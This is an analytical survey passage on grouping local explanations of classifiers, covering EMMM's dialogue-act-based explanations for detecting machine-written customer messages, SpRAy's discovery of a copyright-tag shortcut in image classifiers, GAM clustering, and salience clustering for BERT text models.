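Attackers can use language models to pose as customers. *SPADE* (Li, Han and Yuan, 2025) describes two forms of this attack. In one, attackers send messages meant to trick the system into producing misleading information. In the other, they send so many ordinary-looking requests that real customers can't get through.

Operators usually have no technical training, and a local explanation may not help them much. A reader can guess why "great" might matter in a review marked as spam, but few people have comparable intuitions about which words make a travel request look machine-written. One message in Yuan and colleagues' survey is a request for a travel package to St. Louis for one adult, which the detector labels AI-generated. In the local explanation, the question mark ranks first, followed by "Any" (0.12) and "St" (0.12) as evidence that a machine wrote the message,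 while "Louis" (−0.07) counts as evidence that a person did.

A corpus-wide list of words that generally favour the AI label may include few that occur in this message, and the ranks of those few may come from quite different messages. "Any" might favour the AI label when customers state their travel dates and the human label when they ask about parking, but the list would give it one score for both. Yuan and colleagues therefore pool explanations separately for each dialogue act.

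### From acts to word lists

A dialogue act in EMMM consists of an intent, a domain and a slot. "I'd like somewhere in the west" informs the system (intent) about a hotel (domain) and its area (slot). Yuan and colleagues ignore the value, "west", when grouping, so requests for the west and the north fall in the same group. They extract the acts from the hotel conversations with an existing trained model. For Frames, a collection of travel-booking conversations, they prompt the language model Qwen2.5-7B with a few examples.

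One message often contains several acts, so EMMM also has to determine which words belong to which act. It writes each act out as text, for example "inform or_city (Origin city) Gotham City", and a small language model turns every word of the message and of the act into a vector. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned this model to place messages closer to their own acts than to the acts of random other messages. The similarity $s(t,a)$ between a word $t$ and an act $a$ is the highest cosine similarity between $t$ and any word of the act. A correction then lowers the scores of words and acts that resemble almost everything:

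$$s'(t,a)=2\,s(t,a)-r(t)-r(a)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the average of the word's five highest similarities to acts in the message, and $r(a)$ is the corresponding average for the act. EMMM assigns the word to every act whose corrected score lies in the top tenth of the range between the word's lowest and highest scores. Subtracting $r(t)$ shifts all of a word's scores equally, so only subtracting $r(a)$ can change the assignment.

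The rule assigns each word to the act with its highest similarity score, however low that score is, so even "hi" and "thanks" end up under one. If a message has one act, all its words go to that act. If it has two, each word goes to exactly one of them unless the scores tie.

Neighbouring words assigned to the same act can form a phrase. EMMM replaces specific values in these phrases with placeholders, so that "from August 17" and "from May 3" count as the same phrase. It replaces a value only if the text matches the value in the act exactly. If the extractor records "August 17" but the customer typed "17 August", the date stays in the phrase.

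The attributions come from Faith-SHAP, a relative of SHAP that can also score interactions between features. It estimates the scores from 200 altered versions of each message. A phrase gets the average score of its words. EMMM pools the scores separately for each act and each class (AI or human) and stores the highest-ranked features with their pooled scores. All of this happens offline. When a new message arrives, EMMM extracts its acts, looks up the stored list for each one and adds the scores.

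Take the message "I would prefer a hotel in the west. Could you tell me the price?" It informs the system of an area and asks for a price. Suppose the stored lists for the AI class contain these invented scores:

| Word | Informing of an area | Asking for a price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| would | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| could | not listed | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| prefer | 3.0 | not listed | 3.0 |
| located | 2.6 | not listed | 2.6 |
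| tell | not listed | 1.0 | 1.0 |

"Would" comes first in the combined list although it tops neither act's list. "Located" stays in the combined list although the message doesn't contain it, because the lookup depends only on the acts. The result summarises how the detector treats messages with these two acts, so EMMM shows it alongside a local explanation of the message.

The lookup is fast because the compute-heavy pooling is already done. The one-second output time that Yuan and colleagues claim covers only computing the attributions for the new message and writing the report. The whole process averages 2.2 seconds per message on the hotel data and 4.7 on Frames, and extracting the acts is the slowest step.

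EMMM's verdict on a whole conversation is tied more closely to the local explanation than to the pooled lists. EMMM passes at most three words and three acts from each message to the final classifier and masks the rest, so the classifier cannot use anything outside the local explanation. It still reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.977 on the hotel data and 0.995 on Frames, though a simple neural network using weighted word counts from the full text scored slightly higher on both. EMMM does not use the pooled lists to reach any verdict, so only a separate test can show whether they fit the detector's behaviour.

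### Two ways to pool the scores

Yuan and colleagues tried two pooling scores, and both start by sorting word occurrences by the sign of their attribution. Occurrences that push towards the AI label go into the AI corpus, and those that push towards the human label go into the human corpus.

One score adapts the anchor counts of Mor and colleagues, replacing a word's anchor frequency for the AI class with the number of times the word occurs in the AI corpus. Sorting words by the sign of their attribution works better than sorting by predicted class in one respect: a word that points towards AI counts as evidence of AI even in a message that the detector judges human. The entropy-weighted formula in the GALE study got such cases wrong. But sorting by sign also removes the requirement that an anchor preserve the prediction 95% of the time, so an attribution of 0.001 counts as much as one of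 0.40.

In the original method, the threshold should keep most occurrences of a common word like "the" out of the anchors. Without it, nearly every occurrence counts toward one corpus or the other, so common words can rise in the ranking again. Yuan and colleagues don't say what replaces the non-anchors in the original formula, but the other corpus is the natural candidate. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.5, the score is then twice the word's share of the AI corpus, minus its share of the human corpus. If "the" makes up 5% of both, it scores 0.05, while a word that makes up 2% of the AI corpus and never occurs in the human corpus scores only 0.04.

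The second score, the log-odds ratio with an informative Dirichlet prior, comes from political science. In *Fightin’ Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared the words that Democratic and Republican senators used in speeches about abortion. When they subtracted one party's word shares from the other's, common words such as "to" and "the" ranked highest. Odds ratios instead favored rare words. Republicans' odds of using "April" were 7.4 times those of Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby". Similarly, summing attributions favors common words, and averaging them favors rare ones.

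Applied to the AI and human corpora, their remedy is

$$\delta_w=\log\frac{y^{A}_w+\alpha_w}{n^{A}+\alpha_0-y^{A}_w-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y^{H}_w+\alpha_w}{n^{H}+\alpha_0-y^{H}_w-\alpha_w}$$

$$z_w=\frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y^{A}_w+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y^{H}_w+\alpha_w}}}$$

where $y^A_w$ and $y^H_w$ are the numbers of times word $w$ occurs in the two corpora, and $n^A$ and $n^H$ are the sizes of the corpora. The prior adds $\alpha_w$ imaginary occurrences of the word to each side, in proportion to how common the word is in a broader body of text, and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these over all words. The additions pull the two sides towards each other, and a word with few real occurrences moves most. Dividing $\delta_w$ by its estimated standard error gives $z_w$, which favours differences that rest on more data.

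Suppose that for the act of asking for a price, each corpus contains 1,000 word occurrences, and the prior adds another 1,000 to each. These are invented counts for three of the words:

| Word | AI corpus | Human corpus | Added to each | $\delta_w$ | $z_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| could | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.93 | 3.52 |
| the | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| kindly | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.29 |

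The prior keeps the log-odds ratio of "kindly" from being infinite, but "kindly" still has the highest $\delta_w$, and "could" ranks first only by $z_w$. Yuan and colleagues don't specify whether they rank by $\delta_w$ or $z_w$. For the word clouds that operators see, they weight the log-odds by frequency, which also favours words like "could".

Monroe and colleagues separated the speeches by topic before comparing the parties, a step they call crucial for their purposes. EMMM has the same design, with dialogue acts in place of topics and AI and human text in place of the parties. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of explanations for automated vehicles, instead scores words by comparing one driving context with a background distribution, which finds words typical of that context. In EMMM, this method would rank "price" near the top for price questions, whoever wrote them. Comparing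 AI and human text within an act gives "price" a low score if it points to AI and to humans about equally often.

### The deletion test

Yuan and colleagues test relevance with AOPC-k, the version of the deletion test that removes only words on a shared list. They remove up to 20 listed words from each message and compare the lists pooled by act with a list pooled over the whole dataset.

The hotel data are from SPADE, which contains 616 conversations between people, along with artificial counterparts in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B play the customer and the system. For Frames, Yuan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to generate 1,364 artificial conversations, each paired with a human one. As the detector, they fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small language model, to classify single messages. Its macro-F1 on validation data was 0.92 for the hotel conversations and 0.98 for Frames.

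The grouped lists scored higher than the global lists in all eight combinations of dataset, class and pooling score (two of each). Each difference was significant (p < 0.05) in a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between the two lists for each message, ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in favour of the grouped list outweigh the rest. A small but consistent improvement can be significant if it occurs in enough messages, and the held-out part of Frames should contain about 900 artificial messages, which is plenty.

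The p-values may also be too low because messages from the same conversation are not independent. The scores for different numbers of deleted words are even more closely related, which matters if the test treats them as separate observations.

Yuan and colleagues pooled attributions only from the training set, which improves on the earlier work of van der Linden and colleagues, who built and tested their rankings on the same documents. If the test messages came from the held-out data, as the split suggests, the grouped lists were tested on messages that had not been used to build them.

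AOPC was lower for messages that the detector judged human. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of human language, which makes a given message less likely to contain any of the 20 listed words. Another possible explanation is that deleting words makes a message look more human. The artificial messages in Frames average only 14 words, so removing several leaves a fragment, which may look more like something a person typed in a hurry. Deleting almost any word would then lower the AI probability of a fluent message but hardly affect a human verdict. A random-deletion baseline, which van der Linden and colleagues used for their rankings, would help to check this, but Yuan and colleagues do not include one.

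### More listed words, more deleted text

Yuan and colleagues' explanation of the human scores raises a problem for their main result. Under AOPC-k, a listed word that isn't in the message changes nothing. A list chosen to fit the message's acts will probably contain more of its words, so the test deletes more text. The score can then rise even if the listed words affect the detector's output no more than other words do.

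Suppose removing any one word from a message lowers its AI probability by 0.05. The message contains all four words on the grouped list but only the first of the four on the global list.

| Deleted words | Total drop after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the global list | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| From the grouped list | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
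| Four random words of the message | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The grouped list scores two and a half times as high as the global list but no better than words picked at random from the message.

Overlap has some value, because an operator looking at a price question can do more with words from other price questions than with words about flight dates. The main argument for semi-global pooling is that the same word may point to different classes in different acts. "Any", for example, might point to AI in messages about dates and to people in questions about parking. Pooling by act would keep both effects, while a global list could lose the word. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often a word changes direction between acts, and AOPC-k cannot separate the benefit of keeping both effects from the effect of greater overlap.

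AOPC-global already existed and would have been a suitable measure, because it deletes the same number of words from each message under every ranking. If the act-based scores still did better, they would have ranked the more influential words higher. The test would need the complete rankings instead of the top 20, but the offline phase has to score all the words anyway. Later work on features inside a language model uses a related control, comparing only features that are active in the input.

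Testing other groupings would help explain any advantage that remained. If Yuan and colleagues assigned pieces of text to random groups of the same sizes, the resulting lists would differ from the global list only because each pool is smaller and EMMM adds several lists together, so any gain would have nothing to do with context. Grouping by topic would be a harder comparison to beat, since topic lists should also share more words with the message. Yuan and colleagues claim that acts suit booking conversations better than topics do, but they don't compare the two. An act already includes a slot, such as area or price, that serves as a rough topic. Grouping by slot alone, without separating informing from asking, would show how much the intent contributes.

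The message's own local ranking would be a useful upper reference point. If its AOPC were 0.30, against 0.10 for the grouped list and 0.05 for the global one, grouping would have closed a fifth of the gap between the global and local rankings. Grouping would still be an improvement, but the local explanation would better show an operator which words mattered.

The paper contains none of these comparisons. Yuan and colleagues released it in August 2025 and do not seem to have released a later version with more tests. Their result shows fairly convincingly that grouped lists suit the messages better than global ones, but greater overlap could account for the entire difference.

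### Rare acts, missed acts and crowded messages

Splitting a corpus by act leaves less data for each list. About 430 of the 616 human hotel conversations are in the training set, and a rare act might occur in only a dozen messages. EMMM would still fill that act's list, because it takes the highest-ranked features without requiring a minimum score. In the example above, "kindly" has a $z_w$ of 1.29, below the conventional cut-off of 1.96 that Monroe and colleagues use as an illustration, but it could easily make the top 20 for a rare act.

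Separate priors for AI and human text might help with dialogue acts that have little data. A shared prior pulls these acts towards showing no difference between AI and human text, but the general formula of Monroe and colleagues allows a different prior for each side. If the imaginary AI occurrences came from the whole AI corpus and the human ones from the whole human corpus, acts with little data would follow the global pattern, and acts with plenty of data could still depart from it.

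Errors in extracting the acts affect both the stored lists and the lookup. Suppose the extractor misses the price question in "I would prefer a hotel in the west. Could you tell me the price?" All the words, including "price", then go to the only remaining act, naming an area. If this happened often in the training data, the list for that act would contain many words from price questions. If the same error occurred in a new message, the operator would not see the price list. Yuan and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the extraction or for the matching of words to acts, so readers can't tell how often this happens.

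Messages with many acts lose some of the benefit of grouping. In the paper's sample report, one message has six acts. If the question mark scores 1.0 on all six lists and "adults" scores 4.0 on just one, the question mark totals 6.0 and ranks first, although it was never the strongest feature. Features that appear on many lists matter in many contexts, so the more acts a message has, the more its combined list resembles the global one.

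Adding the lists can also mix opposite effects that grouping by act had separated. Suppose a customer states travel dates and then asks "Is there any parking?" in the same message. In the example above, "any" favoured the AI label in messages about dates and the human label in questions about parking. When EMMM looks up the scores for a new message, it uses the acts the message contains but doesn't check which act each word belongs to. The AI list for dates contains "any", so EMMM shows the word as a sign of AI, although in this question it suggests a human writer. EMMM could avoid the error by matching each word to its act and using only the score from that act. It already has the matching procedure, but running it on every message would take extra time.

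Word lists for single acts cannot represent cues that involve several acts together. For example, five requirements packed into one sentence might suggest that a chatbot wrote it. Yuan and colleagues trained a version of the single-message detector on only the acts, without the customer's wording. Its macro-F1 was 0.64 on the hotel data and 0.74 on Frames, so the choice and combination of acts carry some information, though much less than the full wording.

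### The report and the survey

The operator gets a report that highlights the message's important words and includes a short written explanation and word clouds of the grouped lists. For messages that state travel needs, the AI cloud in the paper's example includes "any options?" and "any recommendations?", while the human cloud includes "my wife" and "friends". EMMM merges overlapping phrases before displaying the clouds, so "I'm looking forward to" and "looking forward to it!" become "I'm looking forward to it!". The merged phrase might not occur in any message and has no attribution of its own.

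The contrast between the clouds may reflect the training data more than chatbots in general. The artificial customers in Frames received a goal that specified the number of adults and children, a list of the information they could ask for or provide, and an instruction not to go beyond that list. A model that follows those instructions will therefore not mention a wife. The cloud may still describe this detector correctly, but an attacker could prompt a chatbot to write differently.

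Li and colleagues tried to remove one such artefact from the hotel data by masking hotel names and other specific details, so that detectors couldn't rely on names the language models had made up. In their experiments, detectors still depended closely on how the text was generated. A neural network trained on conversations that a language model had written in one go had a macro-F1 of 0.91 on conversations between two models, but 0.59 on machine paraphrases of human conversations. An operator who uses the AI cloud as a general guide to spotting chatbots could therefore be misled even if the pooling is perfect.

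The written explanation is easy to understand, but it misdescribes how the detector reaches its verdict. The sample report justifies the verdict by stating that most of the six acts (83.33%) are AI-like. The detector weighs the strength of the evidence from each act instead of taking a majority vote, so one act with a large negative score can outweigh five with small positive ones.

Yuan and colleagues asked 13 people to choose between EMMM's report and a plain explanation for each of four messages, one for each combination of dataset and predicted class. The plain explanation listed the ten most important words and three acts with their numerical scores. Of the 52 responses, 69% favoured EMMM. If the responses were independent, a result this lopsided would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because the same 13 people judged the same four messages.

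Yuan and colleagues also report a stronger preference among people without prior knowledge of how AI models make decisions (71.42%) than among people with it (66.67%). With 13 people and four messages each, these percentages correspond to 20 of 28 responses and 16 of 24. The order would have reversed if one response in each group had gone the other way.

The survey did not test the effect of grouping separately. EMMM's report also replaced a table of decimals with sentences, which many people would probably prefer even without word clouds. Showing half the participants the same report with global word clouds instead of grouped ones would have tested the value of grouping directly. Participants rated EMMM 4.44 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.39 for usefulness, but Yuan and colleagues report no ratings of the plain explanation for comparison.

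The survey also did not measure understanding. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' loan study overrated how well they understood a model until they had to predict its outputs. An operator's task is harder than prediction because it includes noticing when the detector has wrongly flagged a real customer as a chatbot. Yuan and colleagues could have tested this by including some wrong verdicts among the messages and asking participants which verdicts they would overrule.

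## Grouping by similarity of the explanations: finding models that rely on the wrong cue

Yuan and colleagues chose dialogue acts as their groups before computing any explanations. If their detector handled price questions in two different ways, EMMM would still pool them. The alternative is to compute the local explanations first and then cluster them, which groups inputs that the model treated alike. Nobody has to guess the groups beforehand, which helps find cues that nobody expected the model to use.

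Psychologists call reliance on the wrong cue the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used a clustering method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to look for this phenomenon in image classifiers.

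### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges and textures of many small patches and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. On horses, the older design had an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one) of 80.45%, and the network had 81.60%. On sheep, the scores were 49.58% and 74.04%. Judging by these scores, the older design seemed to recognise horses almost as well as the network did.

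To explain single predictions, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the classifier's output and hands it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. If a unit with a relevance of 0.60 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the 0.60 is split into 0.45 for the first input and 0.15 for the second. The result is a relevance map of the photograph, in which every pixel has a score and the scores add up to the output.

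### From relevance maps to clusters

SpRAy first makes the maps comparable by adding up the relevance inside each cell of a 20 × 20 grid. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave much the same results. SpRAy then links two maps if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps.

SpRAy finds the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L=D-W$. $W$ has a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 elsewhere, and $D$ has each map's number of links on its diagonal. If there are no links between groups, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. Real groups usually have a few links to each other, so SpRAy counts the eigenvalues close to zero that come before a jump, called the eigengap.

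If six maps form two separate triangles, the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. Adding one link between the triangles changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56. The maps now strictly form one group, but the jump still comes after the second eigenvalue. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$ to compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

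For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. In one of the four clusters, the relevance lay on the horse and rider. In another, it lay on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it lay on a small copyright tag from a website of horse photographs, near the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. It produced two clusters because its position on the grid differs between portrait and landscape pictures.

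The network's horse maps formed one connected group. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs themselves, these also formed one connected group, sorted by scene and colour. The separate clusters therefore came from how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs.

### Adding and removing the tag

The relevance maps in a cluster are still local explanations, and they could all be wrong in the same way. To check them, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited some pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's prediction barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

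The edits are convincing, but they concern individual pictures. The researchers also compared horse pictures with and without the tag across the whole test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognized considerably more of the tagged pictures than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. This is weaker evidence than editing, since the tagged pictures come from one website and may be easier to classify for other reasons.

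Grouping the pictures by success rate alone would wrongly suggest that the network relied on hurdles. Both classifiers seemed to do better when a picture contained a hurdle, but according to the relevance maps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdle itself. The network used the horse and rider, whom photographers at tournaments tend to catch head-on in mid-jump.

### What an average map leaves out

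The researchers first noticed the tag by looking through relevance maps by hand, but pooling all the horse maps into one average did not hide it. The average map also shows high relevance in the bottom left corner. The tag is nearly always in that corner, so its relevance accumulates there, while the position of the horses varies between images.

For some classes, an average is enough. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) averaged the maps for boats in *Analyzing Classifiers*, an earlier comparison of the two classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier's relevance was concentrated at the bottom of the image, where the water is, while the network's was concentrated in the middle, where the boat is. Since the Fisher vector classifier relied on water in nearly every boat picture, the average describes most of its single predictions fairly well. When Lapuschkin and colleagues later gave the Fisher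 vector classifier a picture of a shipwreck on land, it predicted an aeroplane.

The average for horses doesn't show how the reasons are spread over the pictures. Suppose one classifier places all its relevance on the corner in 20 of 100 pictures and none in the other 80, while another places a fifth of its relevance there in all 100. The average for the corner is 0.20 in both cases, but clustering the explanations distinguishes the two classifiers. If the corner is covered, the first loses all its evidence in 20 pictures, while the second loses a fifth of its evidence in every picture and may still classify them all correctly.

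Neither approach works well when the cue's position varies between images. If the tag were equally likely to appear in any of the 400 grid cells, its average relevance per cell would be 0.20 / 400 = 0.0005, which is too small to notice. SpRAy would also have trouble, because it compares maps cell by cell, and two maps with the tag in different places look unrelated. The network's horse maps form a single group, but this is only mildly reassuring, because we would expect the same result from a network that recognises horses and from one that relies on a cue without a fixed position.

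SpRAy found a pattern that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty space above and below landscape photographs by repeating the border pixels. The aeroplane maps formed several clusters, and in one of them the relevance lay on these padded borders, which for aeroplanes are mostly plain blue sky.

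They checked this finding on many more pictures than they used for the horse tag. For aeroplane pictures, every other way of squaring the photograph lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise in the borders lowered it most, and a sky-blue fill least. For pictures of other things, sky-blue borders raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which get borders at the top and bottom, than for the 900 or so portrait pictures, which get them at the sides. These results fit a learned preference for empty sky above and below. The aeroplane averages cover the whole class, though, and the cluster was a small part of it. Comparing pictures inside and outside the cluster would have tested whether the borders matter most where the maps suggest they do.

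### Typical explanations and their share of the population

In tabular data, a cue is always in the same position, since a feature such as income has the same column for everyone. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) clusters explanations of such data with a method called global attribution mapping (GAM). GAM takes attributions from any local method, drops their signs, and scales them to add up to 1 for each input. It then picks $K$ of these explanations as centres and assigns every other explanation to the nearest centre. In each cluster, the member with the smallest total distance to the others becomes the new centre. GAM repeats the assignment and the choice of centres until the clusters stop changing.

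GAM reports the centre of each cluster, called a medoid, with the number of inputs in that cluster. A lender might learn that "income 0.6, debt 0.3, age 0.1" is the typical explanation for 70% of applicants. A medoid is always the explanation of a real input, whereas an average can describe something that never happens, such as a peak halfway between two real ones.

Much depends on what counts as near. GAM compares explanations as rankings, so that disagreements about important features should count for more. One of its two distances is a weighted form of Kendall's tau, which adds up a penalty for every pair of features that the two explanations put in opposite order:

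$$d_K=\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\mathbb{1}\big[i \text{ and } j \text{ are in opposite order}\big],\qquad w_i=a_i b_i$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the attributions of feature $i$ in the two explanations. The other distance, a weighted form of Spearman's rho, uses the difference in rank, $d_S=\sum_i w_i\,(\mathrm{rank}_a(i)-\mathrm{rank}_b(i))^2$, and is faster to compute. Here are three invented applicants compared with one whose attributions are 0.6 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.1 for age:

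| Income, debt, age | Change of order | Kendall distance | Spearman distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | top two swapped | 0.0324 | 0.36 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | fully reversed | 0.0144 | 0.48 |

In the second row, only income and debt change places. Each has a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the Kendall distance is 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324. In the third row, all three pairs are in opposite order, yet the distance is less than half as large. The formula multiplies the two attributions, so a feature with a high attribution in one explanation and a low one in the other gets a small weight, although that is the disagreement a reader would care about most. Spearman's version gets these three rows right but can fail in the same way. With attributions of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, swapping the top two gives a distance of 0.162, while a full reversal gives 0.072.

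Ibrahim and colleagues' formula for the Kendall distance violates the triangle inequality, although they state that it obeys it. Under the inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The direct distance from the swapped explanation to the original is 0.0324, but the detour through the reversed explanation is only 0.0270 (0.0126 + 0.0144). Two explanations can therefore both be close to a medoid and quite far from each other.

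Two explanations can differ substantially even when the distance between them is zero. Suppose one applicant has attributions of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and another has 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 for the same features. The rankings are identical, so both distances are zero. If the first applicant is the medoid, the summary attributes the second applicant's prediction almost entirely to income, although their local explanation gives the three features nearly equal weight.

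### How far the shares can be trusted

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data in which they knew the right answer. For some inputs only feature A predicts the class, and for the rest only feature B does. A small neural network reached 99% accuracy on the task, and GAM then clustered the explanations of 2,000 test inputs. The table gives the size of each cluster, with the medoid's attribution for its main feature in brackets.

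| Share of inputs decided by A | Local method | Cluster led by A | Cluster led by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | LIME | 953 (0.93) | 1,047 (0.95) |
| 75% | LIME | 1,436 (0.94) | 564 (0.87) |
| 50% | Integrated gradients | 610 (0.89) | 1,390 (0.99) |

With LIME, the cluster shares are close to the true ones. With integrated gradients on the same data, cluster A has 610 members when it should have about 1,000. Integrated gradients computes attributions relative to a baseline input, and the researchers report that cluster sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline, even though they had searched for a neutral one. With DeepLIFT, which also needs a baseline, the medoids varied greatly too. GAM adds population shares to what submodular pick provides, but these shares are also what a different explainer can change most. On real data the true shares are unknown, and the clusters look equally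 tidy whether or not their shares are accurate.

The user also has to choose $K$. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting with the silhouette score, which is high when members are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. For measurements of iris flowers, the score was 0.65 with two clusters, 0.95 with three and 0.78 with four. The three clusters matched the three predicted species for all but one flower. The result is sensible, but grouping by predicted class would have produced nearly the same summary without clustering.

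In other data the clusters may barely differ. For a network that identifies poisonous mushrooms, GAM formed three clusters from the DeepLIFT explanations, and the three shared on average eight of their ten most important features. The researchers take the overlap as a sign that the explanations are consistent. It could also mean that the network has one way of judging mushrooms rather than three, since GAM returns as many clusters as the user asks for.

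They also ran two small studies with people. In the first, 55 online workers saw GAM's bar charts for a credit model and had to remove the three least important of ten features. In 94% of cases, the workers removed the three that the researchers had filled with random numbers. In the second, 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared GAM with submodular pick, and about equal numbers preferred GAM, preferred submodular pick or had no preference. Neither study tested whether a medoid explained the decisions for the other members of its cluster.

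### Film ratings hidden in reviews

The same word can appear at different positions in different texts, so explanations of text have to be matched by something other than position. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, turn each explanation into a list with one entry for every item in BERT's vocabulary. They score the words of a text by the size of the model's gradient, keep the five highest scores, set all other entries to zero and cluster the lists. Two texts count as similar if the same words scored highly in both, wherever they occurred.

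They first tried this on a planted rule, inserting pairs of made-up words into film comments so that each pair determined the label regardless of the rest of the text. BERT learned the rule perfectly. When the researchers took the test comments that BERT had given one of the labels and split them into three clusters, one cluster contained all 227 planted examples and nothing else.

Then they took 2,500 IMDB film reviews that BERT had classified as negative and grouped them into five clusters. Four had similar top words: "terrible", "horrible", "awful" and "worst". The fifth, which held 5% of the reviews, had the top terms "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These reviewers had included ratings such as "4 / 10", which directly reveal the sentiment.

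The researchers searched for typical phrases and found such a rating in 245 of the 2,500 reviews. They then measured each cluster's precision, the share of its reviews that contain a rating, and its recall, the share of all 245 that it includes. The table shows the most precise cluster for each way of representing the reviews.

| What the clustering compares | Precision, 5 clusters | Recall, 5 clusters | Precision, 20 clusters | Recall, 20 clusters |
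|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five words by gradient | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| The same words, as BERT word vectors | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| BERT's own summary of the review | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Top five words by integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.16 | not tested | not tested |

A random selection of reviews would have a precision of about 0.10, so clustering with integrated gradients found practically nothing. Ebert and colleagues chose the gradient method because earlier work had found it the most faithful one for this kind of shortcut in BERT. Someone who picked integrated gradients instead would have seen five clusters, none of them a rating cluster, and might have concluded that the model was fine. The number of clusters had little effect on the word lists, but it determined whether the pattern appeared in BERT's own summary.

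The recall of 0.50 is harder to judge. Most of the ratings outside the cluster were in reviews with at most one digit among the five top words. The gradient method may have missed the rating's influence in these reviews, or the model may not have relied on the rating, for example when a review contains "3 / 10" but also calls the film terrible five times. In the second case, leaving the review out of the cluster is correct. The phrase search shows only that a rating is present. Deleting the ratings inside and outside the cluster and comparing how the predictions change would show which predictions depend on them.

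Ebert and colleagues did run such tests on another model, which detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. They averaged the salience lists of all toxic training comments and took the ten highest words. Then they inserted each word into 10,000 harmless comments and masked it in toxic ones, and did the same with two other lists:

| Word list | Average rise in toxic probability when inserted | Average fall when masked |
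|---|---|---|
| Highest average salience | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Strongest statistical link with the toxic label | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Names of social groups, such as "muslim" | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The pooled list picks out words to which the model reacts, but nearly all of them are insults or swear words, so it doesn't reveal a wrong cue. It also pools a whole class instead of a cluster. The low figure for group names may understate the problem, since the model gives a probability of 0.85 to a comment that objects to disrespect towards gay people. When the researchers clustered the 487 test comments containing "gay", they found harmless groups in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" were also important. These groups, which an average over 13 group names would not show, led them to suggest that anyone adding harmless examples to the training data should choose contexts other than these, which the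 model already handles.

The word lists in these explanations ignore order, so "not good, bad" and "not bad, good" get the same list if their words have the same scores. The lists also miss cues that depend on a comment's length or a word's position.

### From a cluster back to one prediction

The same lists can help someone who starts with a single puzzling case. Ebert and colleagues drew 200 misclassified comments and found 28 whose label they couldn't understand from the text. One was "dogs pee more than they poo", which the model classified as toxic. For each of the 28, they looked up the five training comments that had the most similar explanations and carried the label the model had predicted. The training comments found for the dog comment used "pee" in insults, which suggests that the model had learned to treat the word as toxic in any context.

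The researchers found a plausible reason in 22 of the 28 cases. Lists based only on word statistics led to a reason in 20, so the salience scores may have added little. The researchers acknowledge that "surprising" and "plausible" are matters of judgement, and they didn't test whether masking the suspected words changed the label. Still, nearest neighbours suit a comment at the edge of a cluster better than the cluster's summary does, because they are the most similar cases available, while the summary fits comments near the middle.

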